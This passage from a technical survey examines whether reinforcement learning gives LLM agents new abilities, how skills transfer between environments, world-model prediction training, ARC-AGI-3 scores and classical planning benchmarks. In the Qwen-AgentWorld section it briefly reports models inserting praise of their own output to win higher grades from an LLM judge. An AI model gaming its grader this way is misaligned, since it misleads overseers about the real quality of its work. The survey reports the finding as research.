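They also made tools fail at random during training. Failure rates of up to 5% did little harm, but at 10% the agent learned more slowly and did clearly worse on the final test, where all the tools worked. Developers who train agents on live websites or other unreliable services may therefore lose part of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

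All these scores come from single attempts, so we can't tell from them whether training enabled a model to plan trips that its starting version could never have planned, or only made it reliable at planning trips that the starting version managed once in a thousand attempts.

### New abilities or better selection?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities with the pass@k comparison mentioned earlier. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

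The objective J helps explain this because it rewards success on a single attempt. Training can raise J by moving probability towards solutions that work on many problems, even if a few unusual problems become unsolvable. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked only two problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve, which suggests that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a teacher.

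Smaller experiments gave similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each at least once in 64 attempts. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found that GRPO activated relatively few new attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in similarly small models, while supervised fine-tuning activated many. This finding is consistent with reinforcement learning improving selection, but a small change inside a network can have a large effect on what it does.

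If these results held for all tasks, the base model and the cold start would set the limit on what an agent can do, and reinforcement learning would bring the agent closer to that limit. This would still be valuable because an agent that sends emails or moves money has to get it right the first time, while a coding agent can sometimes make several attempts and run the tests on each. There is also plenty of room for improvement, since Yue and colleagues found that, across six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

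One objection is that the base models were partly guessing. Incorrect reasoning can still produce the right answer, and more attempts make this more likely. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and concludes that RLVR does promote correct reasoning.

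However, guessing can't explain all of these results. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems that the models had solved. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these, with at least one sound argument for 24 and 23 of them respectively. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned. On the AIME itself, the manual check covered only six or seven problems per model, too few to establish whether guessing explains the result.

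Another objection is that the training was too short. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) cites the ProRL experiment, in which reasoning kept improving over thousands of training steps. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, ProRL also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. But *BroRL* (2025) started from a ProRL model that had reached a plateau after 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 attempts per problem brought only marginal gains at first, and the score on a set of reasoning puzzles then fell from 62.10 after 225 more steps to 61.45 after 535. With 512 attempts per problem, the model improved again and overtook the 16-attempt version on mathematics, programming and puzzles in less time.

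This fits the arithmetic of GRPO. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, a group of 16 contains a success less than 2% of the time, while a group of 512 contains one about 40% of the time. Some of the limits researchers observed may therefore come from too little exploration. Higher benchmark scores don't prove that the model can do anything new, though, because better selection among answers it could already produce would also raise them.

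### Combining known skills

To show that an ability is new, researchers need to know what the model could do beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made up string functions and taught a model to apply each one. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to apply combinations it had never practised, including combinations of more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this result. The ability to combine skills also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew the individual skills that task required.

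In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues qualify this finding, reporting that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. They also argue that earlier pass@k comparisons were misleading because the base models already did fairly well on the tasks, so there was little left to learn.

Abdulsalam and colleagues observed a small model develop a new procedure during reinforcement learning. They first trained it from scratch on a game of rewriting strings, with rules such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, rewarding only the correct final letter. The ordinary step-by-step solutions to the harder problems didn't fit within this limit. With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 17.5%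 of 80 test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

It did so by merging steps, learning to go from "bae" directly to "a" instead of turning "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". These merged steps became common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. Fine-tuning on successful attempts alone worked less well, because successful attempts can include invalid steps, which the model also copied. GRPO also used failed attempts, in which invalid steps were more common, and so discouraged those steps.

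This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that a model rarely or never produces beforehand. But the problems were hard because of the token limit, and each merged step replaces a series of rules the model already knew, so the model learned to work more efficiently within a familiar system. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result on simplifying logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model.

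Other experiments show that results depend heavily on what the model practises. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and trained models on each skill separately. The models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost every case they failed when a problem required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on problems made by joining two others, where solving the second required the answer to the first. Accuracy on three-part problems rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

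*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter limit. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when the fine-tuning data included some two-part problems. Without them, practice on long chains did not improve the model, even though it knew each individual skill. This appears to contradict Yuan and colleagues. A plausible explanation is that a model that has never combined skills almost never completes a long chain, so its groups contain only failures, whereas a model that starts with short combinations sometimes succeeds.

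The kind of combination also matters. In Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, models built arithmetic expressions to equal a given number. They mastered expressions that divide the work evenly between parts before those that form a deep, lopsided chain. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had a 4-billion-parameter model write simulations of moving objects. The model's success rate rose from near zero to 60–70% on some unseen combinations, such as a rotating box that also moves, but stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively new kind of motion.

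Together, these results support the view in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that reinforcement learning improves selection where a model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour at the edge of its ability. In practice, this means agents should be trained on whole tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) points out that an agent may know how to search a database and how to change a calendar entry, but be unable to use the search result to decide what to change.

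### The same comparison with tools

Yue and colleagues suggested that models might need to interact with an environment over many turns to find anything new. Long tasks also change what a pass@k comparison means, because over many stages greater reliability becomes hard to distinguish from new ability. Suppose a task has 50 stages and a model has an 80% chance of completing each one, including any repairs. It will finish the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the chance to 95% per stage, it will finish about once in 13. No stage requires a new ability, but the model can now do a task that it would almost never have completed before.

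Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, repeated the comparison with a search tool. They used 100 questions that need two searches, such as one to identify a film's director and another to find the director's nationality. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. With 64 attempts per question, it solved 77 questions before GRPO training on 200 other questions and 81 afterward, gaining five and losing one. The gap between the original and trained models grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

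The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If training had no effect and each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems not used in training, the model also gained three and lost three. Failing 64 times does not prove that a question was out of reach, because a model that answers correctly in 1% of attempts will fail all 64 more than half the time. With a single attempt, the trained model scored 33.5%, slightly below the original's 36.3%.

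The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. After fine-tuning on expert trajectories for the same 200 questions, the model solved only 73. The version trained with GRPO solved nine questions that the fine-tuned version missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned version solved. The fine-tuned version's searches had also become much less varied. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain from GRPO to a shift towards strategies that the starting model already had, especially better use of its search results.

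Zhu and colleagues provide broader evidence. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on FrozenLake, function calling (BFCL), database queries (InterCode-SQL) and programming with test feedback (DeepCoder-MT). The trained models stayed ahead with up to 128 attempts, and the result held for two other models and for tasks on a command line. But the advantage depended on having enough turns. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded at least once in eight attempts, before and after GRPO:

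| Task | Quarter of the turns, before | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before | All turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| BFCL | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the original and trained 4-billion-parameter models in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those in FrozenLake. These figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7% when the experimenters introduced an error beforehand. The trained model succeeded 38.5% of the time when starting from the faulty programs, compared with 22.9% for the original. The trained model's advantage also appeared mostly late in a trajectory.

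The errors were artificial. In FrozenLake they were random moves away from the goal, and in programming they came from a smaller model that damaged the code. The finding is still directly relevant to LeCun's argument that errors compound, because his formula assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mainly improved the ability to repair mistakes. That ability is valuable in work that allows corrections, such as programming, but much less so for an agent whose first mistake deletes a customer's records.

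All the experiments with tools used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the work on mathematics used models of up to about 32 billion, so it is risky to extend the findings to the much larger models that companies deploy as agents. Wu and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms reversed even within their narrow range of sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, two algorithms designed to explore more beat plain GRPO by about 7 points, but at 7 billion, GRPO beat both by more than 4.

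The weakness with few turns seems to come from how the model is trained. Ordinary agentic reinforcement learning gives the same reward to a program that works the first time and to one that works after nine corrections, so it doesn't encourage care in the early turns. Zhu and colleagues changed only the number of turns allowed, drawing it at random for each training task and stating it in the prompt. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the programming task with a quarter of the turns rose from 31.5% to 45.5%. With all the turns, it scored 66.8%, about the same as before.

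## Do skills learned in one environment carry over to new ones?

Researchers usually test an agent in the environment where it practised, so a high score may only reflect familiarity with one set of tools and rules. A general agent must also be able to use its skills in new environments. After practising easy tasks, models do much better on harder ones in the same environment. In environments with other tools and rules, the same training helps a little on average and sometimes makes performance worse. Very few experiments test directly whether practice on mathematics or code makes a model a better agent.

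### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that fits a request; in SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine; in TextCraft, it crafts items as in Minecraft; in ALFWorld, it does household chores; and in BabyAI, it moves around a simple grid world. The researchers divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones by how often the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded before training.

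When that model practised only the easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Practising the hard tasks themselves raised it only slightly higher, to 81.4%. In ALFWorld, practising easy chores raised the score on hard chores from 21.4% to 89.7%. The gain was much smaller in SearchQA, from 10.4% to 21.1%. A plausible explanation is that every household chore in ALFWorld uses the same few commands, so an agent that masters them on easy chores has learned most of what the hard ones require, while a hard SearchQA question may require facts and searches that the easy ones didn't.

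### New tools and new rules

Xi and colleagues also tested each model in the four environments it had not trained in. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Practised in | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four | Best result elsewhere | Worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.7 | BabyAI, +12.2 | ALFWorld, −2.4 |
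| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | WebShop, +18.5 | ALFWorld, −9.8 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | BabyAI, +11.0 | SearchQA, +1.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | BabyAI, +5.9 | SearchQA, −1.6 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | TextCraft, +5.6 | WebShop, −18.3 |

Training in one environment raised scores in a new one in 15 of the 20 pairings. But the average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in a new one, so only about a twelfth of the improvement carried over.

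Before training, the agent in WebShop tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search bar. Training on SearchQA taught it to search for the key details, which works in any search engine. After training on BabyAI, however, its WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. Agents trained in other environments had difficulty in ALFWorld because it answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which doesn't explain what went wrong.

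Practice in several environments gave better results. A model that practised in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9% of a model that had practised only there, and its WebShop score barely changed. One model could also learn all five environments, either in sequence or mixed together. Its tests used the same five environments, though, so we can't tell how it would do in a new one.

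The evidence is less consistent for new environments. Practising in more varied environments can help, but one badly chosen environment can undo some of the benefit. Models that practised in WebShop and one other environment gained 10 to 16 points on TextCraft, compared with 7 points after practice in WebShop alone. Three models practised in TextCraft and then in WebShop, SearchQA or BabyAI, but all three got worse at ALFWorld. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft also cut the WebShop score from 38.3% to 23.0%.

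### What protects skills during training

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, reported a more negative result with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. For a version of the model that went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, practice in any one environment lowered the scores in the other three. After practice in ALFWorld, for instance, its WebShop score fell from 38.3% to 30.5% and its SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%.

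The two groups measured slightly different things. The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues first gave it some training there. When those scores later fell, the model was partly forgetting that training rather than failing to cope with something new. Forgetting can't explain everything, because another version had been trained only in WebShop, and further training there still cut its ALFWorld score from 25.8% to 10.8%.

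Among the choices that limit such damage, reasoning in text before each action made the largest difference. After practice in ALFWorld, the fine-tuned version scored 30.5% on WebShop when it reasoned first and 1.0% when it acted directly. In ALFWorld itself, the version without fine-tuning did slightly better when it acted directly (77.0% against 73.0%). An agent can apparently do well in a familiar environment by learning responses that are useless elsewhere. Reasoning did not always help in new environments, since models that had practised in WebShop did better at Sokoban without it.

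Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped the model keep a skill that the fine-tuning data covered, but not one that the data left out. When the model was then trained on Sokoban, its WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the fine-tuning, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it, because the fine-tuning data included WebShop. The data did not include Sokoban, and training on WebShop lowered the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0% with the fine-tuning but left it almost unchanged without it (12.5% before, 12.8% after). This is a reason to fine-tune on a broad range of environments when it is unclear where the agent will be used.

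Liu and colleagues also noticed that models kept more of their skill in other environments when the training environment had long descriptions and long tasks. Realism mattered little, since training in Sokoban did less harm than training in the more lifelike ALFWorld. Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so the researchers tested part of it directly. They added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training trajectories. Before practising in WebShop, the fine-tuned version averaged 18.0% in the other three environments. This average fell to 13.3% after ordinary practice but only to 17.7% with the added details, which prevented nearly all of the loss but produced no gain.

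### From mathematics to acting

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model trained on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Both became much better at mathematics. On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the score stayed at about 70% after reinforcement learning and dropped to 42.3% after imitation. A comparison of more than 20 open models showed the same tendency.

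The test closest to an agent's work was ACPBench, a set of questions about planning. The base model scored 10.7%, the copy trained with reinforcement learning 65.4% and the imitator 68.6%. Part of this gain probably has little to do with planning, because a base model isn't trained to answer questions and may not give its answer in the expected form. ACPBench also never requires the model to carry out a plan. Yandex's agent tests come closer to an agent's work. Its model repaired more software after a stage rich in mathematics and programming problems, but that stage also included recorded tool use, so it is still unknown how much mathematics alone contributes to a model's ability to act.

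### Learning to predict the environment

Training a model to predict the effects of its actions may also help it gain general skill. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, does this for seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and phones. The model receives the steps so far and the agent's next action, and writes what the environment would return, such as the output of a command. Another language model compares this prediction with the real output and grades its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

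In one experiment, the team trained a model with reinforcement learning on terminal data alone and graded its predictions of how different environments respond. The grades rose from 32.8 to 47.0 out of 100 for terminals, from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 for search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside software. The model chose no actions in this experiment, so the results are not evidence that practice in a terminal makes an agent better at searching.

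These results call for some caution even as evidence about prediction. The gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, and the same five grading criteria apply in every domain, so the model may have partly learned what kind of answer gets a good grade. The Qwen team found models adding praise of their own output to the predictions, and countered this with stricter grading and programs that check some of the predictions.

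To test acting separately, the team took a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, trained it with reinforcement learning to predict single responses, and then used it as an agent without further training. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It also rose from 53.6% to 64.9% on Claw-Eval, a test of everyday digital work that the prediction training did not cover. When the model predicted a result in its own reasoning during terminal tasks, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

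This transfer is striking because the training involved no tool calls and only single-turn tasks. But the team did not compare it with an equal amount of other reinforcement learning. In a different experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the standard Qwen model of the same size scored 65.4% on Claw-Eval without any prediction training. Learning to predict may therefore give an agent much the same skills as ordinary training.

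A good predictor can also serve as a practice environment. The team created 1,000 fictional settings, such as a smartphone market in 2029, and had the model simulate a search engine for them. An agent that practised only there improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a test that requires collecting facts from the real web. An agent that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6. The simulated results deliberately omitted full answers, so the agent had to open pages to find them, and it kept doing this on the real web. On Tool Decathlon, a test with 32 applications, practice with plain simulated tools lowered the score from 32.4% to 31.5%, but practice with added errors and incomplete results raised it to 36.1%.

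### Does a general agent need a model of its environment?

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multistep goals must have learned a model of its environment, which gives a theoretical reason to connect prediction with generality. Their proof shows how to recover that model by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and observing which option it pursues each time.

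Suppose a command works 70% of the time and the agent will run it 100 times. We ask the agent to make either of two things come true, that the command works more than k times or that it works at most k times. A competent agent picks the more likely result, so it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onwards. We can therefore infer the 70% from where the agent switches, without asking it for a probability.

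The proof assumes a finite, unchanging and fully visible environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Real software work can break the last two conditions. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't return to the earlier state, and a language model that samples its tokens may choose differently each time. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents whose choices are partly random.

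In practice, the method can work even when agents are not fully competent. Richens and colleagues tested it on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models had small average errors, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer chains.

The theorem only establishes what must be true of an agent that already succeeds at a wide range of tasks. It does not show that any language model is a general agent, or that predicting text gives it a model of the world. Nor does it show that an agent with a model of the world will succeed, because an agent may know its environment well and still plan badly. The proof also doesn't establish whether an agent that has such a model uses it to plan.

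The theorem's most important limit for transfer is that it covers only new goals within a single environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of what causes what. An agent could therefore have an excellent model of WebShop and still fail in BabyAI.

### Games without instructions

Xi and Liu used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. For the largest models, the best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols,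 and later levels combine what the player had to discover in earlier ones.

The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. If people need 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Reasoning and tool calls between moves don't count as actions, so a model isn't penalized for thinking longer.

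The foundation reports that humans can solve all of the games, but some participants failed at games in the collection. Ten members of the public tried each game without preparation, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline h comes from a middling performer among those who finished the level, so a model that scores 100% does better than a typical participant.

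When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. The foundation gave the models no tools, and they kept only their written replies from one turn to the next. A scaffold from Duke University let Opus 4.6 write code to search its own history. The scaffold raised its score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left its score on another at 0%. The Duke researchers developed the scaffold on three public games, and the foundation treats the result as evidence that such strategies don't reliably carry over to other games.

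The jump to 97.1% also suggests that reading the grid was not the obstacle, at least in that game. *DiG-bench* (2026) examines this by rewriting games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 as short texts, although the texts don't match the games exactly because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. With both settings on, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved anything beyond the first level under the official set-up. Neither setting gives hints about how to play, so the earlier scores understated what the model could do.

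GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on a set of games that the foundation keeps private, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the foundation's standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice. The model reached 99.9% with a different connection, called a provider adapter, EconoTimes reported in October 2026. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% with a provider adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

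A language model can therefore work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and win it about as efficiently as people do. This is much stronger evidence of generality than the small experiments, but the rise from 0.5% to 100% reflects changes in both the models and the set-ups. The foundation released the first public games in July 2025, so developers have also had time to train on similar ones. The foundation believes that such training, deliberate or not, inflated scores on the two earlier ARC tests. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, Gemini 3 used the correct code for the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it.

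The foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones to reduce this problem. Specialised systems can still do well on them. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. In the preview competition a year earlier, Tufa Labs came first with 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. How well GPT-6 Astra's score measures general ability therefore depends on how much practice it had with games of this kind.

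## Can language models plan?

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the rules of the game before making a plan. Researchers in automated planning supply all the rules at the start, so the planner only has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. On tests of this kind, early language models solved almost nothing, but the best recent ones rival specialised planning programs. These models do much worse when they also have to find the facts the plan depends on.

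### What a planning problem contains

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, define a classical planning problem as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩. I is the initial state, a list of the facts that are true at the start. G is the goal, a list of facts that must be true at the end. D is the domain, which fixes the kinds of facts and the actions that exist. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, the next state is

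s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal.

Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In PDDL, the action of driving a truck looks like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?truck ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?truck ?to) (not (at ?truck ?from))))
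```

The words with question marks are variables. Suppose a truck is in London, a package is in Paris, a route connects the two cities in both directions, and the goal is to have the package in London. The domain also has actions for loading and unloading. To load a package, the truck must be in the same city. This plan is valid:

| Action | Why it is allowed | Truck afterwards | Package afterwards |
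|---|---|---|---|
| drive from London to Paris | the truck is in London | Paris | Paris |
| load the package | both are in Paris | Paris | in the truck |
| drive from Paris to London | the truck is in Paris | London | in the truck |
| unload the package | the package is in the truck | London | London |

A plan that began with loading would fail at the first step, because the truck and the package start in different cities. A program can check every row this way, so nobody has to judge whether a plan sounds sensible. Finding a plan is harder than checking one, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. With ten available actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps.

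### When the names stopped making sense

PlanBench turned such problems into a test for language models, with about 26,250 prompts. Its tasks include writing a plan, finding the most efficient plan, predicting what a plan would do, and replanning after an unexpected change. The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time.

In the most revealing part of the test, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names in a domain with misleading words or random strings. This doesn't affect a classical planner, a program that searches for plans using only the formal rules, but it greatly affects a system that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* had argued that such models draw their power mainly from finding patterns rather than simulating a world.

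The results supported that view for several years. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 block-stacking problems with three to five blocks each. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%, but no ordinary model solved 5% of the same problems when the names in them were disguised. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems when the prompt explained how to translate the names back.

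OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of a version with random strings. However, it solved only 23.6% of larger problems that used ordinary names but required at least 20 steps. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati also made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. The model recognised 27 of these as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in every version in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took almost two minutes per problem with random strings.

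Some newer models do well on these tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems in four PlanBench sets, two of them disguised. On the same sets, GPT-5.4 averaged 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4's low score therefore probably reflects the set-up, such as how much the model reasoned before answering, more than its ability.

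La Malfa and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 write each problem in PDDL, pass it to a classical planner and correct the description when something went wrong. This raised its score to 90% on one set and 100% on the other three. An agent with access to a planner therefore doesn't need to plan well itself, provided it can describe the problem correctly. The method didn't clearly help GPT-5.4 schedule meetings and trips, where the hard part is satisfying many conditions at once. These scores are slightly uncertain because a language model graded the answers.

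### The dispute over puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models still had a basic weakness. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

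Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which requires 31 moves, but began to fail at about eight disks, which requires 255. On all four puzzles, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to reason less, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps as well as finding them.

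Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test was faulty. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without certain people meeting. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to these unsolvable versions as failures. Lawsen also cited a case in which a model stopped partway through the Tower of Hanoi and wrote that it was doing so to keep the answer short. When asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

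The objection about River Crossing is decisive, but the one about length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so the solution for eight disks takes around 2,550, while the models could write 64,000. The revised reply concedes that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop early. The programs are also weak evidence of planning, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and the models may have memorized the solution.

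*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the explanation about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. But when given only solvable versions of River Crossing, it reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty.

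This weakness may persist. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the tests to nine families of puzzles and to models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. It describes a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution becomes too long for a model to track the disks. An agent that can run code can get around this simply by writing a program to compute the moves.

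### A contest with classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; results updated in 2026) provides the best evidence that language models can now solve classical planning problems. It compares language models with classical planners on 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes for each task.

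Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three classical planners, solved 234, and the other two solved 227 and 204. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini solved 231 tasks, GPT-5 solved 152 and GPT-4.1 solved none. The table compares Gemini with Scorpion Maidu, whose results don't depend on the names.

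| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names disguised | Did Gemini recognise the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | yes |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | no |
| Floortile (painting floor patterns) | 21 | 25 | 18 | yes |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | no |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | no |
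| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | yes |
| Spanner (fetching tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | no |
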